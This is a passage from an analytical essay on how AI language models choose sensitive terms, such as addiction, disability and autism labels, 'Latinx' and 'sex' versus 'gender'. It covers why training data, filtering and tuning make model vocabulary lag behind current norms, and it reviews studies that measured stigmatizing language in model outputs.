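Majority usage is relatively easy to measure, and readers understand it. Specialists now recommend "alcohol use disorder" for serious drinking problems. But in *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems*, Morris, Boness and Hartwell (2025) note that the public barely recognizes the phrase and probably understands "alcohol dependence" better. A model writing a leaflet for the public has good reason to use words that readers know.

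The people a term describes are often a small minority, so their objections hardly show up in a count of usage. Kang and colleagues describe a study by the linguist Helena Halmari of how the *Houston Chronicle* and Google News referred to people with "mental retardation" between 2002 and 2007. Only about a quarter of the phrases put the person first, and most of the rest were like "mentally retarded man" and "the mentally retarded". A model that followed majority usage would have written the same in 2007, three years before Congress removed the term from federal statutes.

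The majority view can also be hard to identify. Someone has to decide whether to count speakers or documents, and whether a Texan newspaper and a Nigerian one belong in the same count. Most people may have no opinion about a word used mainly by specialists.

### Style guides

Professional bodies and newspapers publish guides on which terms to use. A guide has an edition and a date, so a developer can state which version a model follows, and anyone can check whether it does. Its editors can also give weight to objections from a small group that a count of usage would miss.

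But guides disagree. The American Psychiatric Association has recommended person-first language in its diagnostic manual since 1987, while the American Psychological Association has also accepted identity-first language since 2020. A developer who wants a model to follow a professional guide therefore has to choose one. Language authorities also disagree about "Latinx". The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists it, but the Royal Spanish Academy leaves it out of its dictionary and rejects "x" as a gender-neutral ending.

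Many writers also ignore the guides. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 12 Australian newspapers from 2008 to 2019, which found that journalists wrote "obese person" or "the obese" much more often than "person with obesity", contrary to published advice on writing about weight. The gap didn't close over those years. A model that copied the newspapers would go against the guides most of the time.

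A more basic objection is that professionals write the guides and may not share the preferences of the people they write about. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* covers 382 studies in which researchers involved autistic people or others in the autism community. Identity-first language ("autistic person") appeared in 54% of the studies. Where researchers only informed community members about the work, 84% of studies used person-first language ("person with autism"), but where the community controlled the research, every study used identity-first language. This suggests that a guide's advice on autism will depend on who writes it. It doesn't prove that community control changed the wording, since researchers who already say "autistic person" may be more willing to hand over control.

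### Governments, and words that divide the parties

Government terms have legal force and can create usage that others follow. In 1976 Congress passed a law to improve data on Americans with roots in Spanish-speaking countries. The label "Hispanic" was less familiar then but spread after federal agencies adopted it and surveys such as the 1980 census used it widely. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for federal statistics, made the official label "Hispanic or Latino". For a benefits form or a legal brief, the official term is usually the only safe choice.

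In other cases, it is less obvious whose norm a model should follow. Bosman and Thijs (2023), in *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community*, note that many government bodies, including the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommend person-first language. They also quote the autism advocate Lydia X. Z. Brown, who argues that anyone who needs the word "person" to remind them that autistic people are people didn't believe it to begin with. Governments also differ in which words they regulate. In 2023, New Jersey replaced "alcoholism" and "drug addict" in its statutes with "substance use disorder" and "person with substance use disorder", and the governor of Arkansas banned "Latinx" from state documents.

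An election can quickly reverse official wording. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "sex" instead of "gender" in the policies and documents it covered. The order defined sex as a person's unchangeable biological classification as male or female. Supporters and opponents of the change each consider their own word accurate and the other side's political. Supporters say that sex is a biological fact, that laws protecting women need a word with one stable meaning, and that "gender" had let officials bring a contested theory into government documents. Opponents say that gender identity is a real part of people's lives that "sex" does not describe, and that without a word for it, agencies will find it harder to count transgender people or protect them from discrimination.

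A second order that day renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, kept the old name while acknowledging the new one, and the White House then barred its reporters from some events. By the government's standard, a model trained in 2024 was now out of date on both names, although a later president could restore them with another order. The model's name for the gulf was still correct by the AP's standard.

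People who disagree politically can still agree on a politically charged word. Axios' *Survey* (2026), which covers Pew's latest findings, reports that Hispanics who voted for Kamala Harris and those who voted for Trump differ deeply in how they see their own identity, but almost nobody in either group had adopted "Latinx". Democratic politicians who used the word may even have lost some Latino votes because of it, according to research by Marcel Roman and Amanda Sahar d'Urso that Latin Times reports. A model that used "Latinx" to sound progressive would be using a word that most of the progressives it was describing don't use.

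### The user's own wording

The fifth option is to let the user decide. Users usually know more about their readers than a chatbot does, and they may belong to the group the term describes. Morris and colleagues advise against "alcoholic" but make an exception for people who describe themselves that way, especially in Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), where the label can be part of recovery. Suppose an AA member asks for help with a talk that begins "I'm an alcoholic". A model that changed this to "I'm a person with alcohol use disorder" would follow specialist advice but make the talk worse.

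Suppose a retired nurse who learned "mentally retarded" as the correct clinical term uses it when asking a model to write a leaflet for families at a day center. The nurse means no harm and would probably be glad of a warning. If the model copies the phrase, the nurse finds out that it is outdated only after the families have seen it. Copying every user's vocabulary also makes it impossible to tell whether the model has learned that a word is out of date, and it doesn't settle which word to use when the user hasn't supplied one.

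A model should defer more to a user's word for themselves than to a user's word for other people who will read the text. When the word is for other people, it seems better for the model to add a short note about it and let the user decide than to copy or correct it silently.

### Is this word policing?

Many people find even a short note about wording irritating. They see such corrections as policing that treats ordinary speakers as suspects and rewards those who keep up with the latest vocabulary, without changing the lives of the people the words describe. The people a norm is meant to protect can feel policed too. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* warns that identity-first language, though now preferred in the autistic community, might alienate autistic people who prefer other terms or are told they use the wrong words. The objection is stronger against a chatbot than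 against a pedantic friend, because the chatbot can make the same correction in millions of conversations.

Some of the evidence supports the skeptics. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, described a person to 238 young adults in one style or the other and asked how important various traits were to that person's identity. The word order made no difference. Kang and colleagues also cite studies in which people who preferred person-first language were no more tolerant than others, and showed no less stigma towards addiction. (Those studies compared people's preferences, so they can't tell us what happens to a listener who hears one phrase or the other.)

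Addiction researchers have the best reply, because in their field a label can affect whether somebody gets treatment. Morris and colleagues argue that "alcoholic" carries strong negative stereotypes, and they link the word to people avoiding treatment. They also object that it divides drinkers into alcoholics and everyone else, so someone who drinks at a harmful level but doesn't fit the stereotype can conclude that they don't have a problem. This argument would hold even if nobody took offense at the word.

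The reply is also less strict than the objection suggests. Morris and colleagues accept that a term can increase stigma in one setting and reduce it in another, so they don't ask AA members to change their language. However, their recommendations rest partly on their own judgment, and a link between a label and avoiding treatment doesn't show that changing the label would bring more people into treatment.

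The two sides may be talking partly about different kinds of words. *Changing Language May Not Be Enough to Change Public Perceptions* describes an experiment in which students judged a mental illness to be more permanent when they read a noun ("is a schizophrenic") than when they read an adjective or a phrase with "has". A noun like "alcoholic" may therefore do harm that "autistic person" does not. If so, a model has better grounds for avoiding certain nouns than for correcting anyone's word order.

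### What the developers have published

The behavior policies that the large AI companies publish give general principles and leave most choices of words to the model.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override rules at the "root" level. One of these rules requires fairness, which OpenAI explains as "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". For example, a model must give the same proof the same grade whether the student is called Mike or Maria. "Guidelines" rank lowest, and context can override them without an explicit instruction, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate will get some swearing. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level, to "avoid being paternalistic". This favors the user's own wording, within limits. An earlier version included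 a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The changes OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* in August 2026 mainly concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that on political and social topics Claude should "adopt neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology where possible". A business that builds on Claude can generally change this default. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support".

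The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users from spreading hate speech with Google's models, but it doesn't help a model choose between two respectful names.

Neutral wording is a sensible aim, but it can't settle the hardest cases. A model can report that one side says "sex" and the other "gender", but it still has to pick a word for its own sentences, and half its readers may see the choice as partisan. What counts as neutral also changes. "Mentally retarded" was once the neutral clinical term, and a model trained on text from that time would have used it while following Anthropic's rule. A policy that names no words doesn't itself go out of date, but a frozen model applies it according to what was considered neutral in its training data.

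### One notice, five answers

Suppose that a librarian in Ohio asks a chatbot for a website notice about a weekly quiet hour "for people suffering from autism". The five standards lead to different notices:

| Standard | The quiet hour is for... |
|---|---|
| The people named | "autistic people", the preference of 87% in the U.S. survey |
| Majority usage | either "autistic people" or "people with autism", if the even split among people with no connection to autism is typical |
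| A style guide | either phrase under the psychologists' manual, "people with autism" under the psychiatrists' |
| The government | "people with autism", as the CDC recommends |
| The user's own wording | "people suffering from autism" |

Only the last standard keeps "suffering from", which Halmari counted as politically incorrect in her study of newspapers. If the library were in Utrecht and the notice in Dutch, the first row would probably change to the Dutch for "people with autism".

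For the Ohio library, the best response is probably to write "autistic people" and add one sentence telling the librarian that many autistic adults dislike "suffering from" and that "people with autism" is a common alternative. The visitors then get the wording most of them are likely to prefer, and the librarian can still change it.

A model that always wrote "people with autism" would be out of date according to the first row of the table and up to date according to the fourth. Anyone measuring how many years a model has fallen behind therefore has to choose which row to use as the standard.

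## How does a model learn which terms are acceptable, and how old is what it learns?

Developers' published policies leave most word choices to the model, so its vocabulary depends largely on how it was trained. The training text mixes all five standards in proportions nobody chose, and much of it is years old. Developers filter this text before training and tune the model on examples and ratings afterwards. Either step can bring the model's usage closer to current norms or leave it further behind.

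### Copying the proportions

In next-word training, the model gives every possible next word a probability and incurs a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual next word falls. Suppose that in many similar sentences, a fraction p of writers chose "disabled" and the rest chose "handicapped". If the model gives "disabled" the probability q, its average penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

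which is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by copying the proportions in its training text, whether or not the more common word is the polite one.

For example, nineteenth-century Polish printers spelled words like "commission" either *komisya* or *komisja*, and new rules made the second form standard only in 1918. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The newer spelling made up 33% of cases in passages kept out of training, and the largest model used it in 27% of cases when given neutral prompts. The margins of error are about 16 points either way, but two modern Polish models used the newer spelling more than 95% of the time.

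The model copies the proportions of older and newer terms found in text that resembles what it is reading. When Kocur placed four old newspaper passages that used only the older spelling before the prompt, the largest model's use of the newer spelling dropped to 3%. The modern models' use of it also dropped, but only to 45% and 77%. A chatbot that reads a 1970s case file will probably favour the terms used in such files, even if it normally writes like a recent newspaper.

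### What the filters take out

C4, a collection of English web text, is an influential early example of filtering. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One filter dropped every document that contained a word from a blocklist. Dodge and colleagues also host a version without this filter so that others can compare the two.

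A blocklist filters out pages for containing a word, regardless of how they use it. It removes abusive rants, but also essays by people reclaiming a slur and style guides that explain why a word is offensive. The training data then contains fewer insults, but it also loses the pages that state the norm outright, which could most directly teach the model that a word's standing has changed.

The list also reflects the norms of the time it was written. Pages containing a word that later became offensive pass the filter, and when a group reclaims a listed word, the group's own writing that uses it is still excluded until somebody edits the list.

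*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) lists C4 among the training data of the later open models RedPajama, OLMo and LLaMA. Other developers moved away from counting words on the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that blocked 4.6 million web domains and scored each page's address for suspicious words, weighted by severity. A filter like this can keep a disability charity's page about an offensive term.

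### What tuning changes

Tuning uses far less text than next-word training, but it can still change a model's habits.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) started with three existing models, the largest with 70 billion weights. For every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, they trained a separate version of each model further on that decade's bestselling novels, using 593 books in all. Each version then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times. The share of answers that put a woman in a leading role rose from 8% for the 1950s version to 22% for the 2010s version.

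With 50 answers per prompt, that is a rise from about 4 answers to 11, and some of the other trends are uneven. The share of answers that blamed Muslims for defacing a monument was 36% for the 1980s, 26% for the 1990s and 38% for the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in the 2000s to the attacks of September 11, 2001, though the share was almost as high for the 1980s. Still, fewer than a hundred novels seem to be enough to shift a modern model's answers towards another decade.

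Tuning can also make a model trained on old text more modern. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931. To avoid teaching it modern manners, they built the first tuning examples from sources such as old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. But they then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate talkie's answers, which they concede "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". A smaller version wrote in listicles after this process.

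In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter with TypewriterLM, which they trained on books and records from 1700 to 1913. Each answer in their tuning examples could use only words from the old passage it was based on, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". They argue that asking a modern model to imitate old prose isn't enough, because its habits persist in its choice of words. Tuning should also influence a commercial chatbot's choice of terms, even if nobody asks its raters about them. Its lag behind current usage can be shortened by up-to-date raters or lengthened by old rating guidelines.

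Some evidence suggests that tuning doesn't affect everything a model learns. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) compared two ways of finding out what year a model treats as the current one. One is to ask it. The other is to give it phrases like "In 2021 there" and check whether it is more likely to continue with "was" or "is". The year its grammar implies is the first for which present and future forms are more likely than past forms.

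Van Adrichem and colleagues followed two OLMo 2 models through training. When asked directly what year it was, the models settled on 2023 only after tuning on example conversations. The year implied by their verb tenses was already set before tuning and did not change afterward. When the researchers tuned eight models on examples with altered years, the implied year moved to the target in only one. If terms behave like tenses, tuning could teach a model to answer correctly when someone asks about a word, while its own word choice still follows older habits. This is only a guess, because the study did not test terms.

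### A formula for the lag

A simple calculation shows roughly how much lag comes from the age of the training text alone, before any filters or tuning.

Suppose that an old term's share of usage falls at a steady rate λ (lambda) per year, while the amount of new text written each year grows at a rate g. Let s be the term's share in today's text. Text that is a years old used the term e^(λa) times as often as today's text does, but there is only e^(−ga) times as much of it. Averaging over text of every age gives

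average share = s × ∫ e^(λa) e^(−ga) da ÷ ∫ e^(−ga) da

with both integrals running from a = 0 to infinity. As long as g is greater than λ, the first integral equals 1/(g − λ) and the second equals 1/g, so

average share = s × g / (g − λ)

To turn this into years, we can ask how long ago new text used the term as often as the training average does. That was T years ago, where e^(λT) = g / (g − λ), so

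T = ln(g / (g − λ)) / λ

If λ = 0.083, roughly the rate at which stigmatizing addiction terms disappeared from American grant abstracts, and text grows at g = 0.30, then the training average is 0.30 / 0.217 = 1.38 times the current share, and T is 3.9 years. If 20% of new documents contain the term, a model that copies its training text will use it as if about 28% did.

These numbers are illustrative. The growth rate is an assumption, and it matters a lot: with g = 0.15, the same term would leave the model 9.7 years behind. The speed of the change matters too. With g back at 0.30:

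| Half-life of the old term | λ | Training average ÷ current share | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.017 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 8 years | 0.083 | 1.38 | 3.9 |
| 3 years | 0.231 | 4.35 | 6.4 |

For a slow change, the lag is close to the average age of the text, 1/g or 3.3 years, and hardly anyone would notice it because usage has barely moved in that time. A fast change is much worse. The half-life of "Negro" was about two years when American pollsters dropped it, which makes λ about 0.35. Because that is greater than g, the first integral becomes infinite and the formula fails. A word's share of usage can't exceed 100%, so the actual average depends on how common the word was before it began to fall. A model trained in 1974 on everything then in print would probably have seen "Negro" far more often than "Black".

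The formula counts every text once and equally, but developers delete duplicates, which removes some reprints of old material, and often give selected text extra weight. OLMo 2's next-word training ended with a smaller, higher-quality mix of text, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that this moved the year implied by the models' grammar from 2021 to 2023 in one model and from 2022 to 2024 in a larger one. Developers could similarly shorten the lag by favoring recent text at the end of training.

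The formula also counts every appearance of a word as evidence that the word is acceptable, even in a sentence like "Do not write 'the mentally retarded'", which teaches readers to avoid the phrase. A model can learn this lesson too, and a few thousand such sentences might teach it more about the norm than millions of ordinary uses. The formula would then be too pessimistic, at least when someone asks the model about the word directly.

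### Stated and effective cutoffs

The formula starts counting at the model's knowledge cutoff, but the cutoff a developer states can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues tested this by finding which version of a text a model predicts best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's *perplexity* on them, a score that rises as the model's predictions get worse. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

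Models trained on the Pile, an early open collection of text, were best at predicting Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the collection. Several newer models matched their data less closely. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting articles as they stood in 2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons why a model's information can be older than its stated cutoff date. New snapshots of Common Crawl contain a good deal of old material, including Wikipedia text copied to other sites. The software that deletes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so an article's old versions can outnumber its current one. If Wikipedia's editors replace an outdated name throughout an article, the training data may still contain the old wording many times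 and the new wording only once.

In 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues found the same problem in later models. They repeated the Wikipedia test on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, and estimated its effective cutoff as May 2019, more than four and a half years earlier. Their own test, which uses the verbs "was" and "is", gave a cutoff in 2022 for the same model. Across 13 models, the verb test's estimates differed from the stated cutoffs by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia test.

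The verb test is the better way to recover a cutoff that a developer hasn't published, but the Wikipedia test may be more relevant to terms because it reflects the wording a model has seen most often. The two results for Llama suggest that what a model learns has no single age, since it can treat 2021 as the past and still match the prose of 2019 best. Gaps of three to five years are in the same range as the formula's 3.9, although this is partly luck because the growth rate is assumed.

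### Text from after the cutoff

Drift after training adds to this lag. An early study that measured this drift was *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021). They trained a model with 287 million weights on text up to September 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, some of which came from the two test years.

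The older model's perplexity was 16% higher than the comparison model's on the larger of two news collections, 6% higher on the other, and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. The gap grew as the test text got newer. Larger models deteriorated in the same way, and a smaller model trained on recent text could outperform a model 60% larger that was not.

These averages cover every word in the text, so one outdated term would barely affect them. The results for new words are more relevant to our question. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that had become common since training, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. It also predicted "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter" poorly, which refer to subjects that people had begun to discuss differently.

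The model predicted a new word much better once the word had already appeared in the document. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word came up and 76 the second time, if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could read, because the model could copy it. A frozen model can therefore use a new name that somebody supplies, even if it would never have produced the name unprompted.

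The effect persists in more recent, far larger models. Talkie has about 45 times as many weights as the 2021 model. Levine and colleagues tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and found that it was worse at predicting descriptions of events after its 1930 cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. Its performance leveled off for later events. Luo and colleagues found a similar decline for TypewriterLM and other historical models on 2,344 events, while Llama 3.1 8B, which has presumably read about all of them, showed none.

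### Models that have read only old text

Talkie and TypewriterLM are extreme examples of outdated models, because their makers tried to remove every text written after a certain year. If usage and attitudes come from the training text, such models should reproduce those of their period, and by most accounts they do. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and can offend users. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report that the Ranke-4B models they built reproduce the moral judgments of their periods more reliably than modern models do. Neither group gives figures.

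Kocur gave models of different sizes the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period. A model with 107 million weights wrote that the Jewish tavern-keeper spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a common antisemitic stereotype of the time. The largest model, with 349 million weights, imitated a population study and made up contradictory numbers. A prompt like this is likely to elicit prejudice, so Kocur also collected 2,577 of the largest model's continuations of neutral prompts, which came from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group.

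In 12.4% of these continuations, the model brought up such a group anyway. Kocur read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged 3 of them prejudiced by a written definition, which suggests a rate of about 1% across all the neutral continuations. With so few cases, the estimate is very rough, and the top of its likely range is seven times the bottom. A model can evidently absorb a prejudice that appears readily when the subject comes up but only rarely otherwise, so testers who use only neutral prompts might miss most of it.

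Five modern language models graded 301 of the continuations using the same written definition, and the share each classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. When one language model is used to check another's language, the result can therefore depend heavily on which model does the checking.

Kocur's largest model also misinterpreted a name newer than its training text. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It matched the unfamiliar name to the closest thing in its training text. A frozen model may similarly misinterpret a recently reclaimed slur and treat a friendly remark as an insult.

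Training text also contains little about changes made shortly before the cutoff. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a classical Chinese model on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. But its coverage of events declines from about 1820, because officials did not compile the court chronicles of the next reign until 1856. Modern publishing is quicker, but a name adopted three months before a model's cutoff still has little time to reach textbooks, case reports and forums.

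A small amount of well-chosen text can make up for some of this. Liu trained two smaller models on the same text, except that one model's training data also included later court records and some other later books, an addition of 2.7%. In a test on a history of China's last dynasty, events after 1840 were about 33% harder to predict than earlier ones for the model without the additions, relative to a modern model. The extra text cut this gap to 16%. This was an easy case because the added records were close to the history's own sources. For a renamed illness, the equivalent might be a few thousand recent articles that use the new name.

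Old text also reflects who got to publish and whose papers a library kept. Göttlich and colleagues repeat a warning that historical models can reproduce the hierarchies of the archives they are trained on. Nearly four fifths of Kocur's corpus came from a single digital library, mostly from newspapers and magazines. The people described in those publications did not necessarily write any of the text, so a model trained on it learns much more about what editors called them than about what they called themselves.

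Keeping modern attitudes out of such a model is also harder than keeping out modern facts. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced the leak to a periodical that a library had filed under the year of its first issue. They note that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in the same way. These are harder to recognize than a law with a date, because finding them requires someone to think of the right questions and then judge the answers.

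## Which terms do current models use, and do they know when a term's standing changed?

Developers train a commercial chatbot on old and new text and then tune it on examples and ratings, so nobody can tell from the training text alone which words it will choose. Researchers instead ask it questions and read the answers. They have done this on a fairly large scale for addiction, where official guidance lists the words to avoid.

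### Addiction terms in 14 models

Yichen Wang and colleagues published one such test in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine* in 2025, which Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* summarizes. They asked 14 language models 60 questions, 20 each on alcohol use disorder, alcohol-related liver disease and substance use disorder. Two physicians checked every answer against language guidance from the U.S. National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) and National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA). A third physician settled ties, according to Walter's *Unmasking AI Bias* (2025).

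The physicians found at least one stigmatizing term in 35.4% of the answers. Common ones included "substance abuse", "addict", "alcoholic cirrhosis" and "dirty" for a positive drug test. All 14 models used such terms, some more than others. When the researchers added instructions about language to the prompt, the share fell to 6.3%. (Mass General Brigham calls this an 88% reduction, which fits the odds of a stigmatizing answer. The share itself fell by 82%.)

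Longer answers did worse, and some of that is simple arithmetic. Walter puts the rate at about 2.5 stigmatizing terms per 1,000 words. If the terms were scattered at random, the chance that an answer of n words contains at least one would be

1 − e^(−0.0025n)

which is 22% for 100 words and 63% for 400. The real chances are probably lower, because an answer that uses "alcoholic" once is likely to use it again. But a wordy model will still look worse than a terse one with the same vocabulary. The scoring also treats an answer with one "alcohol abuse" the same as an answer full of "junkies".

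Models seem to choose terms better for some conditions than for others. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026), a review of language models in addiction care, cites a 2024 study of ChatGPT by E. Hackl. ChatGPT often used person-first language for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but was far less reliable on addiction, where it sometimes used a stigmatizing term unprompted.

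Both studies are old for this field. Wang and colleagues used the versions available in mid-September 2024, and Hackl's ChatGPT was older still.

### Newer models, program code and disability

A 2026 test used much newer models and a different vocabulary. Programmers have long called a controlling machine the "master", the machines it controls "slaves", and a list of permitted users a "whitelist". In 2020 GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, changed the default name for the main version of a new project from "master" to "main". The Linux Foundation, which oversees many freely shared software projects, helped set up an initiative to replace such terms.

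*From Codebases to LLMs* (Tan, Rahman and Tan, 2026) tested four leading models on 18 functions (named blocks of code) from Linux Foundation projects. Each function's name contained a term on the initiative's list. The researchers blanked out the term wherever it appeared and asked the models for their three best guesses at the missing word, without mentioning inclusive naming.

Four of the functions were controls containing "abort", a standard command name with no accepted replacement. Every model had "abort" among its three guesses every time, so the method works when the code leaves little choice. But Tan and colleagues include these four in their headline result, that models recovered the old term in 61% to 83% of cases. Without the controls, 14 functions remain:

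| Model | Old term as first guess | Old term among three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

All four models usually rank another word first, often a recommended replacement, with the old term close behind. This is hard to interpret because the missing word was in fact "master" or "whitelist", so predicting it was correct. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen these functions in training. The test shows that the models still associate the old terms with the places programmers used them, but not how often they would write "whitelist" in a new program.

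The evidence on disability terms is thinner. *DisaBench*, by the Microsoft researchers Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), tested Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 on 175 prompts about disability. Annotators with disabilities judged whether each answer was harmful. Eighteen of the prompts contained a contested term, and the annotators judged 18.8% of the answers to these prompts harmful, or about ten answers. The rate for all prompts was similar, at 17.5% or 23.6% depending on how the researchers handled disagreements between annotators.

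"Harmful" here includes pity, stereotypes and bad advice, so the 18.8% isn't a rate of outdated words. Kim and colleagues conclude that harm from terminology depends on culture and time. They make a good case for culture, since "handicapped" is a government term in French but offensive in English, and the annotators thought half the 18 prompts applied only in certain regions. But the annotators judged everything by the norms of one period, so the study can't show how the same answers would have been judged five years earlier or later.

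### Guidance older than the models

Almost none of these failures can be drift after training. The White House drug policy office published its guidance on addiction language in January 2017, and NIDA followed in 2021. By April 2024, Harvard Gazette's *Alcohol is dangerous. So is 'alcoholic.'* (2024) had reported that NIAAA preferred "alcohol use disorder" to "alcohol abuse", "alcohol dependence" and "alcoholism". Wang and colleagues tested their models five months later. The guidance on code was about six years old when Tan and colleagues ran their test. Both sets of failures count as lag because the models must already have been behind the guidance when their training ended.

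Drift could have added slightly to the use of stigmatizing terms, but it can't explain why they appeared in more than a third of the answers if it moved at the pace seen in the grant abstracts. There, the old terms lost about 8% of their share each year.

Whether the models lagged depends on whether they are compared with the guidance or with the language on liver centers' websites, which in 2024 was years behind the guidance. *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease* reviews the websites of 114 American liver transplant centers. Of the 82 that described alcohol use disorder or a liver disease linked to alcohol, 72 (87.8%) used stigmatizing terms. Wei Zhang, a gastroenterologist, worked on both this review and the chatbot study. The chatbots' rate was lower, at 35.4%, but a whole website has more text in which a stigmatizing term could appear than a single answer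 does.

### Where the old words come from

Averaging over the training text is the obvious possible cause, and the liver websites give it some support. According to Walter, models were more than twice as likely to use a stigmatizing term when asked about liver disease as when asked about alcohol use disorder. Specialists' websites show a similar pattern. Among addiction psychiatry websites at the same institutions, 46.2% of those that described alcohol use disorder used stigmatizing language, about half the rate for the transplant centers. If averaging is the main cause, newer training text will help only as fast as specialists change how they write.

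Official names may explain part of the same result. Many doctors learned "alcoholic cirrhosis" as the name of a disease, and a model may use it to name the disease rather than to describe the patient. The names of both institutes also contain outdated terms, as Mass General Brigham points out, so a chatbot that refers a parent to the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism uses two discouraged words even though the advice is good. A fair test of chatbots should leave such names out of the count, because it would otherwise record errors that training could not fix.

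A third possibility is that models copy the user. de Vries and Schaub report that the models in Wang's study used "addict" and "alcoholic" particularly often when the question used them. Hackl found the same pattern with a much milder phrase. ChatGPT wrote "cancer patients" in every answer when the question used that phrase, and switched to "patients with cancer" when the question did. Copying can't explain the terms that ChatGPT introduced by itself, but it means that a test's result depends on how the questions are worded.

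The user's wording can affect a model's decisions as well as its vocabulary. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports a test of nine leading models on descriptions of patients with conditions such as obesity and cirrhosis. Stigmatizing language in the descriptions skewed the models' clinical decisions.

The last possible explanation is weak tuning, meaning that the model has learned the better word but tuning hasn't made it the default. The drop to 6.3% when models were told to avoid the terms doesn't prove this, because the instructions included lists of forbidden terms and preferred phrasing, and the models only had to follow them.

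*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) provides better evidence by testing whether a model can recognize problem terms in someone else's writing. GPT-4o and trained members of the disability community both annotated ableist language, and disabled participants then read both sets of notes. The participants agreed with the two sets equally. They preferred GPT-4o's notes for their consistent and accessible style, but valued the emotional depth of the human ones. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is of the same generation as the models in Wang's study, so at least one model of that period could identify and explain ableist language when given that task.

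This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' study of dates, in which tuning changed what a model said when asked about the year but not the year its verbs implied. Raters probably penalize slurs heavily but accept "alcohol abuse", because most don't know anyone objects to it. If so, tuning would do little to reduce the use of terms that only specialists avoid.

Recognition isn't always this good. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) describes research by the nurse scientist Teenu Xavier and colleagues on finding stigmatizing terms in clinical notes. Results varied with the model's size, its settings, the prompt and the type of note. Giving the models examples of stigmatizing language improved all of them, which suggests that none had fully learned the norm in training.

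In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) found that models and autistic annotators labeled contested sentences in systematically opposite ways. However, the models were fairly small, and the researchers chose sentences on which the annotators had at first disagreed.

We can't tell from Wang's results how much of the 35.4% each cause accounts for. A study could separate the causes by asking every question twice, once with the old term and once with the new, and not counting official names. Running the same questions on an open model before and after tuning would show how much the tuning contributed.

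### Was the word always offensive?

A model can learn that a word is offensive today without learning that it was once polite. This matters when someone asks it about an old document. The designers of the 1974 stamp captioned "Retarded Children Can Be Helped" meant well, and W. E. B. Du Bois defended the word "Negro" in 1928. A model that applied today's norms to both would wrongly interpret them as contemptuous.

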